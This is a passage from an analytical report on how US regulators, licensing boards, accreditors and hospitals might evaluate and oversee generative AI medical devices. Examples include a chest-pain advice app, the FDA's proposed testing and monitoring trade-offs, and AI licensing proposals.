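| Method | What happens | Weakness for a chest-pain app |
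| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes information from past patients | It can't ask them anything new |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its output is kept out of the patient's treatment | Patients don't answer its questions or act on its advice |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | Actors know what to report and don't have to decide about their own health |
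| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | They judge the advice, but not what a patient does with it |
| Prospective study, sometimes randomised | Researchers follow people from when they start using the device | It is slow and expensive, and rare harms need many participants |

Shadow deployment is an excellent test for software that reads heart tracings, because the hospital soon learns which patients had a heart attack. Shadow deployment and records of past conversations are much less suitable for testing a conversational app, because in both cases nobody answers the app's own questions.

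Of the five methods, only a prospective study could measure whether the man calls an ambulance. A maker could complete the other four without measuring the loss that Bean's team found after the model had given its answer. An experiment like Bean's isn't one of the five, though the FDA might accept one as a variation on standardised patients. WSGR reports that for some uses the agency would consider evaluating the person and the AI as a team, as Bean's experiment did. The FDA would do well to add such experiments to its list, at least for devices that advise patients at home.

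A maker must also decide what to compare its device with. WSGR and Innolitics mention an established right answer, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and the performance of a median clinician. Matching the median clinician is a higher standard than it sounds, because the device would be at least as good as half of all clinicians. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, including late care or none. At three in the morning, the man's alternative to the app may be a search engine. An app that is somewhat worse than a doctor could still help him, but it could harm someone who would otherwise have called a doctor.

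### No pass marks or sample sizes

The FDA doesn't set a passing score for any of the ten elements. It also doesn't set the number of cases or patients, and asks the public how makers should choose it. Covington notes that the paper doesn't explain how a function's place on the grid determines which tests it needs. A company could therefore place a chest-pain app near the top of the grid and still not know whether the app needed a trial.

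Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step. Device developers derive acceptance criteria from design inputs, which are written requirements for what the product must do. The paper doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary, a question Lenz says should arguably come before the rest.

Suppose a maker wrote a testable requirement such as "The app must tell at least 99 in 100 people with an emergency to seek emergency care by its third reply." By the 3/*n* rule, the maker would need about 300 independent emergencies without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. A company can simulate 300 emergencies in an afternoon. If 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency, it would have to follow about 15,000 people to find 300 real ones. Unless the FDA sets a sample size for clinical confirmation, makers will have a strong reason to rely on simulated cases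 for the strictest targets and use a small clinical study to show that nothing went obviously wrong.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring afterwards

The idea that could change companies' plans most concerns when they have to produce the evidence. Innolitics quotes the FDA as considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once people are using it. The monitoring could take three forms:

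- repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, and after changes to the device, against thresholds set in advance
- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model.

The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work, and how anyone would evaluate the supervisors.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before release tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with these submissions and has proposed this trade to the FDA since 2024, but the long wait for the Nairobi trial's results supports its case.

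The trade makes most sense for faults that arise after release, since no earlier study could have found them. It is riskier for faults already present at release. Suppose the app has 50,000 users a month, of whom 1,000 have an emergency. If the maker has tested 300 emergencies without a failure, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be 1%, or ten people a month. If the FDA accepts 60 such tests instead, the rate could be 5%, or 50 people a month. If clinicians then reviewed a random 1% of the conversations, they would read 500, including about ten emergencies. At the 5% rate, they would have a 40% chance of seeing any missed emergencies in the first month.

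The maker could do much better by having clinicians review every conversation that mentions chest pain. It would also have to find out what happened to those users, because a transcript doesn't show who was having a heart attack. Repeating the benchmarks every month can show that the device has changed, but it probably won't reveal a weakness that the same cases didn't reveal the first time.

Lenz doubts that the FDA would accept the trade. The agency has said in earlier guidance that data gathered after release may allow it to authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks that the FDA's ideas for monitoring may need new legal powers, whereas those for testing before release seem to fit existing processes. The current quality rules require a maker to verify its device again when it changes the design,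 but a generative device's performance can drift without a design change.

The FDA already has some means of requiring monitoring, since it could include monitoring in the special controls it writes when it grants a De Novo request. But a clearance like UpDoc's comes with no new controls. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

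Even with clear powers, the FDA would need people to read the monitoring reports, and it has been losing staff. It would also have to be willing to stop sales of a device that patients already rely on, which is harder than refusing permission to sell it. To avoid giving up evidence in return for only a promise, a sensible version of the trade would set in advance the date of the first report, the number of emergencies it must cover and the result that would suspend sales.

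### When the supplier changes the model

A company that builds a medical app often rents the model behind it from a supplier, and the app sends each patient's message to the supplier's computers for a reply. The supplier can therefore update the model without the app's maker changing anything or knowing about it.

Makers can partly protect themselves. Covington says the FDA is asking about mechanisms such as contracts and technical controls. Innolitics recommends that makers negotiate notice of any change and a fixed version of the model. A fixed version solves the problem only until the supplier retires it. Innolitics has also suggested to the FDA that makers rerun a performance test every night to detect unannounced updates. This would limit how long patients used an untested model, but some would have used it before the test found the change.

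The maker then has to know whether it may switch. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering rules for changes that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. If a supplier gave less notice than the FDA needed for a review, the maker would have to withdraw the app or run it on a model the agency had not authorised.

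A predetermined change control plan could avoid this, but Hall Render notes that makers may struggle to specify changes to generative devices in advance. A maker can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet, but it can specify which tests any new model must pass, using the pre-release results as the baseline. This seems workable if the tests include conversations with people and the plan covers only changes within the same intended use.

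The FDA also wants more information from the suppliers. It asks whether they would use device master files, which it already uses for other components. A supplier would submit confidential information about its model to the FDA, and app makers could refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares the supplier to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want to share its recipe with a drug company, but the FDA has to know what is in the capsule.

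According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks and the supplier's commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the app's maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

For the chest-pain app, the commitments about updates would probably be the most valuable part of the file. A reviewer could learn little from the model's architecture about whether the app recognises a heart attack, and the maker has to test that anyway. A promise of six months' notice before withdrawing a version would give the maker time to test the next one.

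Filing would be voluntary, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier that sells mainly to the general public may see little benefit in sending a regulator a list of its model's failures. Innolitics thinks some suppliers could use the files to attract medical customers. That might work if several suppliers compete for those customers, but an app maker that depends on one large supplier has little power to demand a file.

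### More than 500 comments

The public had until 19 October to respond. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. The main disagreements are about the grid, the word "competency", and who should be responsible for a device's safety.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the views of a business federation whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models. The Chamber supports using two axes to assess risk, but says that neither makers nor reviewers yet have a consistent way to place a device on them. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns against abrupt boundaries between categories, because a company could design its product to stay just inside one with lighter requirements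 without making the product safer. This concern is fair because companies already shape their claims to stay within the exemptions for wellness products and decision support.

The Chamber is less persuasive when it asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. Its example, a tool that collects information for a later clinic visit, is clearly less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose now. But the grid can already reflect that difference through what the tool does and what an error could cause. The FDA's concern is that patients can't check the output. Bean's experiment supports this, although the mammogram experiment showed that professionals miss errors too.

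The Chamber also objects to measuring "competency", because it thinks the word could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate. These correspond closely to E.2 and S.1, so the dispute is largely about the word. The word could still matter if a company advertised its app as "clinically competent" after passing tests for one narrow use.

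Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about being left with the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for a device's safety and performance, because its makers are best placed to evaluate it. Giving makers this responsibility makes sense for the ten benchmark elements but works less well for monitoring, since a hospital knows what happened to its patients and the maker often doesn't. The FDA has asked how makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should divide that work.

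The American Hospital Association had already asked for more attention to how AI devices perform after release. In a comment on an earlier FDA request, it argued that gaps remained in their monitoring, according to 24x7. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI that protects patients while supporting innovation. Many companies could agree with that, but the AMA seems unlikely to welcome much less testing before release. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes an op-ed on Utah's prescribing pilot in which the AMA's Dr Whyte wrote that doctors must trust that systems have been "rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care".

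The dispute about the FDA's powers predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, thought the agency's existing tools were sufficient before and after release, while the American College of Radiology thought the FDA had to update its routes to market. If AdvaMed is right, the FDA could start accepting lighter evidence in return for promised monitoring without waiting for Congress. If Lenz's doubts are justified, a company that reached the market this way might later be able to challenge the monitoring.

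Patients also sent comments. Outside the formal process, the neuroscientist and autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, criticised the FDA's paper for not mentioning neurodivergent users. An autistic patient may take a question literally or describe pain in an unexpected way, so the app may get different facts. The FDA could easily add such users to R.2, but makers would have to recruit real people for the test, because nobody has shown that simulated patients reproduce these differences well.

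Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA planned to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices. If Lenz is right about the law, the agency could first issue guidance on benchmarks and clinical confirmation, and wait to require monitoring until it knows whether it needs new powers.

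## Regulators, licensing boards, accreditors or hospitals: who should decide

The FDA's proposal borrows from the way doctors qualify but leaves the decision with a device regulator. Other people would give the decision to someone else, or split it. There are five main candidates:

- The device regulator, in the US the FDA, reviews products that count as devices and can stop their sale.
- A licensing body for AI would treat a system more like a doctor. No such body exists yet.
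- State medical boards license doctors, investigate complaints and can suspend people from practice. They have no general authority over software.
- Accreditors and other private assurers check organisations or products against a standard, usually for a fee and at the applicant's request.
- The hospital chooses which systems to buy, decides who may use them and can switch them off.

### The case for a licence

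Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the US license generative AI much as it licenses clinicians. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea for systems that work without a clinician reviewing each case.

In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained how this would work, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first take all three US medical licensing exams and any relevant specialty exams, and would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate. It would then see patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, as in a medical residency. If it did well over a set number of patients, it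 would get a one- or two-year licence for a limited job, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing without a clinician. A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department would run the scheme, funded by fees from developers, and its certificates would bind the states.

Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal similarly proposed in JAMA Health Forum that either the FDA or a new public-private review board could certify the systems (summarised in Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025) suggested a similar approach as a long-term option for tool-using agents, which would gain more autonomy only after performing safely with less.

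Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The US has too few doctors. Tools that help doctors work faster can't close the gap, because the number of doctors limits what the tools can add. Systems that handle some care on their own could.
2. Language models can now do much of the thinking that primary care requires.
3. Device law suits products with a fixed, narrow function. Nobody can test every conversation with a generative system before its release, or foresee everything it will do afterwards.
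4. Society already has a way to entrust open-ended medical work to people whom nobody can test completely. It uses exams, supervised practice, a limited scope and repeated checks.

The first premise shows that a good system would be useful, but not that any particular system is ready. In Bergman's own example, a clinic has lost all its clinicians. If the AI can't prescribe without a clinician, that clinic still can't give a patient antibiotics, so the first licences would add less capacity than the argument implies.

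The second premise is true of exams and written cases, but much less clearly true when real patients supply the facts. The best models already do so well on licensing questions that the exam stage would screen out almost no serious applicants, so nearly all the screening would have to happen during the supervised period. The "set number of patients" is therefore the most important figure in the proposal because, as in Utah's pilots, a clean record over a few hundred patients can't rule out rare serious errors.

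The third premise has wide support, including from FDA staff. But the agency's August paper suggests that a device regulator could adopt exams, supervised use and regular retesting without calling the result a licence. A licence would mainly add a disciplinary system and local permission. Under the scheme of Bressman and colleagues, which Penn LDI sets out in a table, a digital board would receive complaints, put a system on probation or require changes to it, and keep a public database of disciplined models. Each hospital would also decide which licensed functions the AI may perform there, as it now decides which operations a surgeon may do.

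Some supporters have a commercial interest. Patel works at Google, which develops medical AI, and his article with Blumenthal would treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device", which could exempt Google's products from device law. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are also lobbying for a single national licence to avoid separate approval in each state. If the test were easy, a national licence would give the companies what they want but do little for patients. Bergman accepts that federal law should override state law, but only if it comes with a real federal standard.

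### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. The same medical exam score is better evidence about a graduate than about a model. The graduate has spent years on wards, where supervisors saw how she treated patients and whether she admitted her mistakes. She knows what pain is like, and she would be ashamed to hurt someone through carelessness. The exam tests her knowledge, and the board relies on her training and character for much of the rest. A model may have the knowledge but no equivalent of that training and character. In Bean's experiment, exam scores did little to predict how well people did with a chatbot.

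A supervised period partly answers this objection because it lets clinicians observe the model's conduct directly. Testers can also examine a model far more thoroughly than they can a doctor. They can give it 10,000 cases, repeat each one 20 times and then have someone deliberately try to make it fail.

Copies of a model also fail together. Suppose one doctor in 100 is dangerously wrong about a common drug. Among 1,000 doctors, about ten are wrong, and a patient who asks for a second opinion will probably see a doctor who isn't. Now suppose 1,000 clinics use a model that has a 1% chance of being wrong in the same way. The expected number of affected clinics is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. If it is 1,000, a second opinion from another copy will repeat the mistake. However, one correction can fix every copy overnight, while a medical board would have to identify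 the ten doctors before it could retrain them.

Discipline gets harder for the same reason. When a board suspends a doctor, her patients can usually see a colleague. If a federal office suspended a model that 1,000 rural clinics depended on, all of them would lose it on the same day, so the office might hesitate to act. Any licence for such a system should name a fallback, perhaps the previous version or a telephone line staffed by clinicians.

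Model updates are a problem for an annual licence too, since it could cover versions that nobody has examined. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning updated benchmarks every year, which would detect slow changes but not an update made the week after the test. The licence would have to apply only to the version tested, or be suspended whenever the system changes until it passes again.

Finally, a doctor making a decision knows that she could lose her livelihood if she harms patients. A model has no livelihood, but a licence could still deter the company that makes it, only if the company can't escape discipline by retiring the model and applying again with its successor. A public record of discipline should therefore follow the company as well as the model.

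Liability is the other deterrent, and the proposals differ on who should bear it. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable when the AI has a restricted licence or performs higher-risk functions, and shift liability to the developer as the AI gains autonomy. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery*, which opposes licensing products that practise independently, would place liability with whoever can best reduce the risk. That rule seems better because only the developer can prevent the model from making errors, even in high-risk functions where a supervising clinician can catch some of them.

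In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) liked the proposal's flexibility but thought some central regulation would still be necessary, because someone has to examine a model's potential for harm before patients use it. They also doubted whether a licensing system could develop enough expertise in AI.

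### Whether a physician must stay in charge

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors, related specialists and medical students, wants physicians to keep the final decision. In June 2026 it wrote to Utah's medical board that AI should "complement, not supplant" clinicians' judgment (American College of Physicians, 2026). The ACP accepts AI for routine administrative help. It opposes letting AI renew prescriptions alone unless there is physician oversight, a system for reporting harm, and independently validated evidence that this is safe, effective and fair.

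The letter also says a high rate of agreement with physicians isn't enough by itself. The ACP wants evaluators to look for significant problems the AI misses, renewals it wrongly refuses and worse results for underserved groups. It also wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform.

Emanuel, who co-wrote the JAMA licensing proposal, takes the opposite view. In August 2026 he published an essay in the same journal with Abe Baker-Butler, the AI investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal, who co-founded an AI health company. Medical Economics quotes them as arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates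 clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

The ACP and Emanuel's group agree that clinicians are unreliable at checking AI. The ACP warns of automation bias in its letter, yet it asks for more physician review. Emanuel's argument applies only where the AI is consistently better, which someone independent has to establish for each task. The trials in Nairobi and Kano found no clear gain in patients' outcomes or in plans judged by doctors who had examined the patients, so it is unproven that AI is consistently better in general primary care.

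Doctors' organisations have an interest too, since AI may take over some of their members' paid work. Their objections should therefore be examined carefully, but a neutral scientist would want the same evidence that the ACP asks for.

### What the accreditors examine

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit that accredits hospitals, launched a certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare in June 2026. It used governance playbooks from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies. When the two announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said they aimed to spread good practice in over 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. URAC, another private accreditor, has a programme with separate tracks for organisations that use AI and companies that build it.

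| Scheme | Who applies | What assessors examine | Does it certify that the AI is safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commission | Hospitals and health systems | Governance, data management, bias, monitoring, staff training | No |
| URAC, user track | Organisations that use AI | Management of risk and business, monitoring of performance | No |
| URAC, developer track | Companies that build AI | The same areas, with a module for developers | No |

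Assessors for the Joint Commission's AI certification scheme check whether a hospital has a sensible way of judging AI products and their uses. The scheme does not validate individual products, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) says it does not judge which uses of AI are appropriate.

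Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certificate in July. Certifying the 18-hospital system took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive, although the system had already been using its own rules for four years. Three weeks is enough time for an assessor to check that a committee meets and that somebody monitors each tool, but not to test all the AI in 18 hospitals, which the scheme doesn't require.

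URAC is less careful in its publicity. Its description of the accreditation states that URAC does not certify an AI system's safety or effectiveness. But on the page announcing in September that eight organisations, none of them hospitals, had earned the accreditation, URAC promises to help ensure that tools are "safe, ethical, effective… and ready for patient care". A hospital manager who sees the seal on a vendor's website is more likely to remember that promise than the disclaimer.

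Industry also helps shape these standards. URAC's *Health Care AI* says that major technology companies sat on the committee that advised on its standards, and tells developers that accreditation can "accelerate market entry". Engineers from those companies know things that a committee of physicians doesn't, so excluding them would be a mistake. The larger problem is that applicants pay the accreditor and can choose another one. The FDA charges companies fees too, but a company that dislikes its decision can't take the application to a competing agency.

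Voluntary schemes also struggle to attract the organisations that most need checking. Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that few organisations will seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and that regulators are unlikely to require something few organisations do. The Joint Commission could overcome this problem more easily than URAC because Medicare accepts its ordinary hospital accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. Adding AI rules to that accreditation would affect thousands of hospitals that never apply for a separate certificate.

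A testing laboratory could examine the AI itself by running the finished product on secret cases, along the lines Obermeyer proposed. To prevent makers from shopping for the most lenient laboratory, a regulator could collect the fees and assign each product to a laboratory.

### The hospital's own checks

Until such laboratories exist, hospitals must judge most products themselves, and they will soon have less information for doing so. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required certified record software to give users a model card listing 31 facts about any predictive tool supplied with it. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developers validated it and how well it performs.

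The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, proposed in December 2025 to end this requirement. It issued the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), and also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back other parts of its plan, but the final rule still removes the model card requirement.

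ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that their cost discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule should govern the safety of algorithms. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes but didn't mention the cards in its statement.

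Most commenters wanted to keep the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, which makes ONC's point about busy clinicians largely irrelevant. Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, makes the same case in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. He proposes keeping the disclosures in machine-readable form, with a new version for each update, so that hospitals can check them continuously.

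That would have been a better reform. A card contains only the vendor's claims about its own product, so it can't replace a test, but it gives the hospital specific claims to check. Michigan's researchers learned something useful about the Epic sepsis model by comparing its results with those Epic had reported. ONC is also relying on the FDA to protect patients from tools that Congress removed from the FDA's authority. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large system will probably get them, while a rural hospital with one possible supplier may have to accept what it is offered.

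24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association told the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical means to oversee complex AI. But the association also asked the agency not to extend new monitoring rules to decision-support software that isn't legally a medical device. That would leave oversight of this software to hospitals, including those the association says may be unable to do it.

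A single hospital sometimes has enough patients to test a tool. Suppose it has 1,000 stays a year and, as in the Michigan study, 7% involve sepsis, or 70 cases. If the software flags 23 of them, or 33%, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true share is between about 22% and 44%, which is precise enough to show that the tool is poor. But somebody has to read the records and decide which patients had sepsis, and the result arrives only after a year. If an error affects one patient in 1,000, the hospital would expect only one case a year, so it would have to pool its data with other hospitals'.

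British hospitals have similar gaps, although they belong to a national health service. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical competency in the age of AI* cites a 2025 study by Oskrochi and colleagues in which more than 70% of NHS trusts had no documented safety assurance for the AI tools they were using.

In June 2026, US health department officials said that health organisations wanted help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, the department finalised the removal of the disclosures.

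A simple first step is to record what the AI recommends and what people then decide. Medicare has such records for WISeR, a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports, from documents released in October, that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So for every 100 requests, reviewers approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denied treatment. Without these records, nobody outside the pilot could have connected the AI's lower approval rate with that incentive, and a hospital that doesn't keep its own records won't notice a similar pattern.

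### Medical device or medical practice

In the US, the federal government regulates medical products and the states regulate the practice of medicine. This division worked well enough when only people practised medicine, but an AI that examines a patient's answers and writes a prescription appears to fall under both kinds of regulation.

Two groups that write model laws for state legislators want states rather than the federal government to regulate clinical AI. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would create a new class of healthcare provider for autonomous AI and recognise its work as "a professional clinical service rather than a federally regulated commercial device". Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) asserts state sovereignty over the practice of medicine and would create separate licences for AI that informs and AI that acts alone. It also says that regulation must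 not protect the economic interests of human clinicians.

Law360 reports that the lawyers who question the FDA's authority over such systems also worry about confusion among regulators. Their doubts about the FDA's role have some basis in federal device law, which doesn't limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition. Congress didn't want the FDA supervising doctors' decisions. Testing "clinical competency" also sounds closer to a medical board's job than testing a pump does.

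The text of the law still favours the FDA, because its definition of a device has no exception for software that diagnoses or treats disease as well as a doctor. The more of a doctor's job a product takes on, the more clearly it meets the definition. A state can license the product as a provider, but it can't change the federal definition, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. The protection for practitioners also covers only devices already legally on the market, so it doesn't help a product that has never been authorised.

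The FDA can't decide who may prescribe in a given state, so an AI that prescribes alone may need permission from both the FDA and the state. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber only if the state had authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* describes a form of state licensing that would automatically recognise software the FDA has cleared. That gives clearance too much weight. UpDoc got its clearance through a comparison with an older insulin calculator, which is little evidence that it is fit to be a state-licensed provider of anything else. The Cicero plan would also limit some damages for companies that follow its rules. Software can't fear for its livelihood, so limiting what its maker might have to pay would weaken one of the few remaining deterrents.

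Utah's medical board claimed the role of deciding what counts as good practice when it objected to Doctronic's pilot. Similar disputes could follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Licensing proposals differ on the boards' role. Bressman and colleagues would give them continuing oversight and discipline, with a federal body to coordinate, while Bergman would keep states out of certifying competence and leave them to set rules on supervision and scope. Bergman's approach seems more practical, because 50 boards examining one model would repeat the same work, and a company could start with the most lenient board.

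### How the five compare

| Candidate | Legal power | Clinical expertise | Independence from makers | Access to the system | Power to withdraw approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA | Strong for devices, none for other software | Good, but with fewer staff than in 2023 | Public body, partly funded by company fees | The maker's test results; often little about the foundation model | Can stop sales nationally |
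| New licensing office | None until Congress acts | Would have to recruit it | Would depend on developer fees | Whatever Congress grants | Could suspend a system nationally |
| State medical boards | Over people who practise in the state | Strong in medicine, weak in software | Good, though doctors may see AI as a competitor | None by right | Can discipline a doctor, not a model |
| Accreditors and laboratories | None unless a law or a buyer requires them | Varies | Weak if applicants choose and pay them | What the applicant shows; a laboratory could run the product | Can withdraw only their own certificate |
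| Hospital | Can refuse to buy, and can set terms by contract | Strong in large centres, thin in small ones | Good unless it helped develop the product | Real patients and records, but rarely the model itself | Can switch the system off the same day |

Splitting the decision between hospitals and the FDA would use the strengths of both. Hospitals are the only candidates that routinely learn what happened to their patients, and only the FDA can already stop a product everywhere. For the clinic's potassium agent, the FDA or a laboratory it appointed could test the agent's medical reasoning once. Each hospital would then test the agent in its own records system and report failures to the FDA. An accreditor could visit hospitals to check that they had done this. A small hospital might share the work with its neighbours, or wait to use the agent until they had tested it.

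This leaves a new licensing office with less to do than its supporters hope. Creating one would take an act of Congress, a budget and scarce staff, and much of its work would duplicate the FDA's. The stronger reason for a new law is that some software is currently outside the FDA's authority, but Congress could extend that authority without creating another agency.

None of these arrangements helps the 58-year-old man at home if his chatbot isn't a device. A licensing law might not help him either, because a company that says its chatbot is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" could also say that it isn't autonomous clinical AI. Whichever body Congress chose, the law would have to define which systems it covers by what they do when someone describes chest pain.
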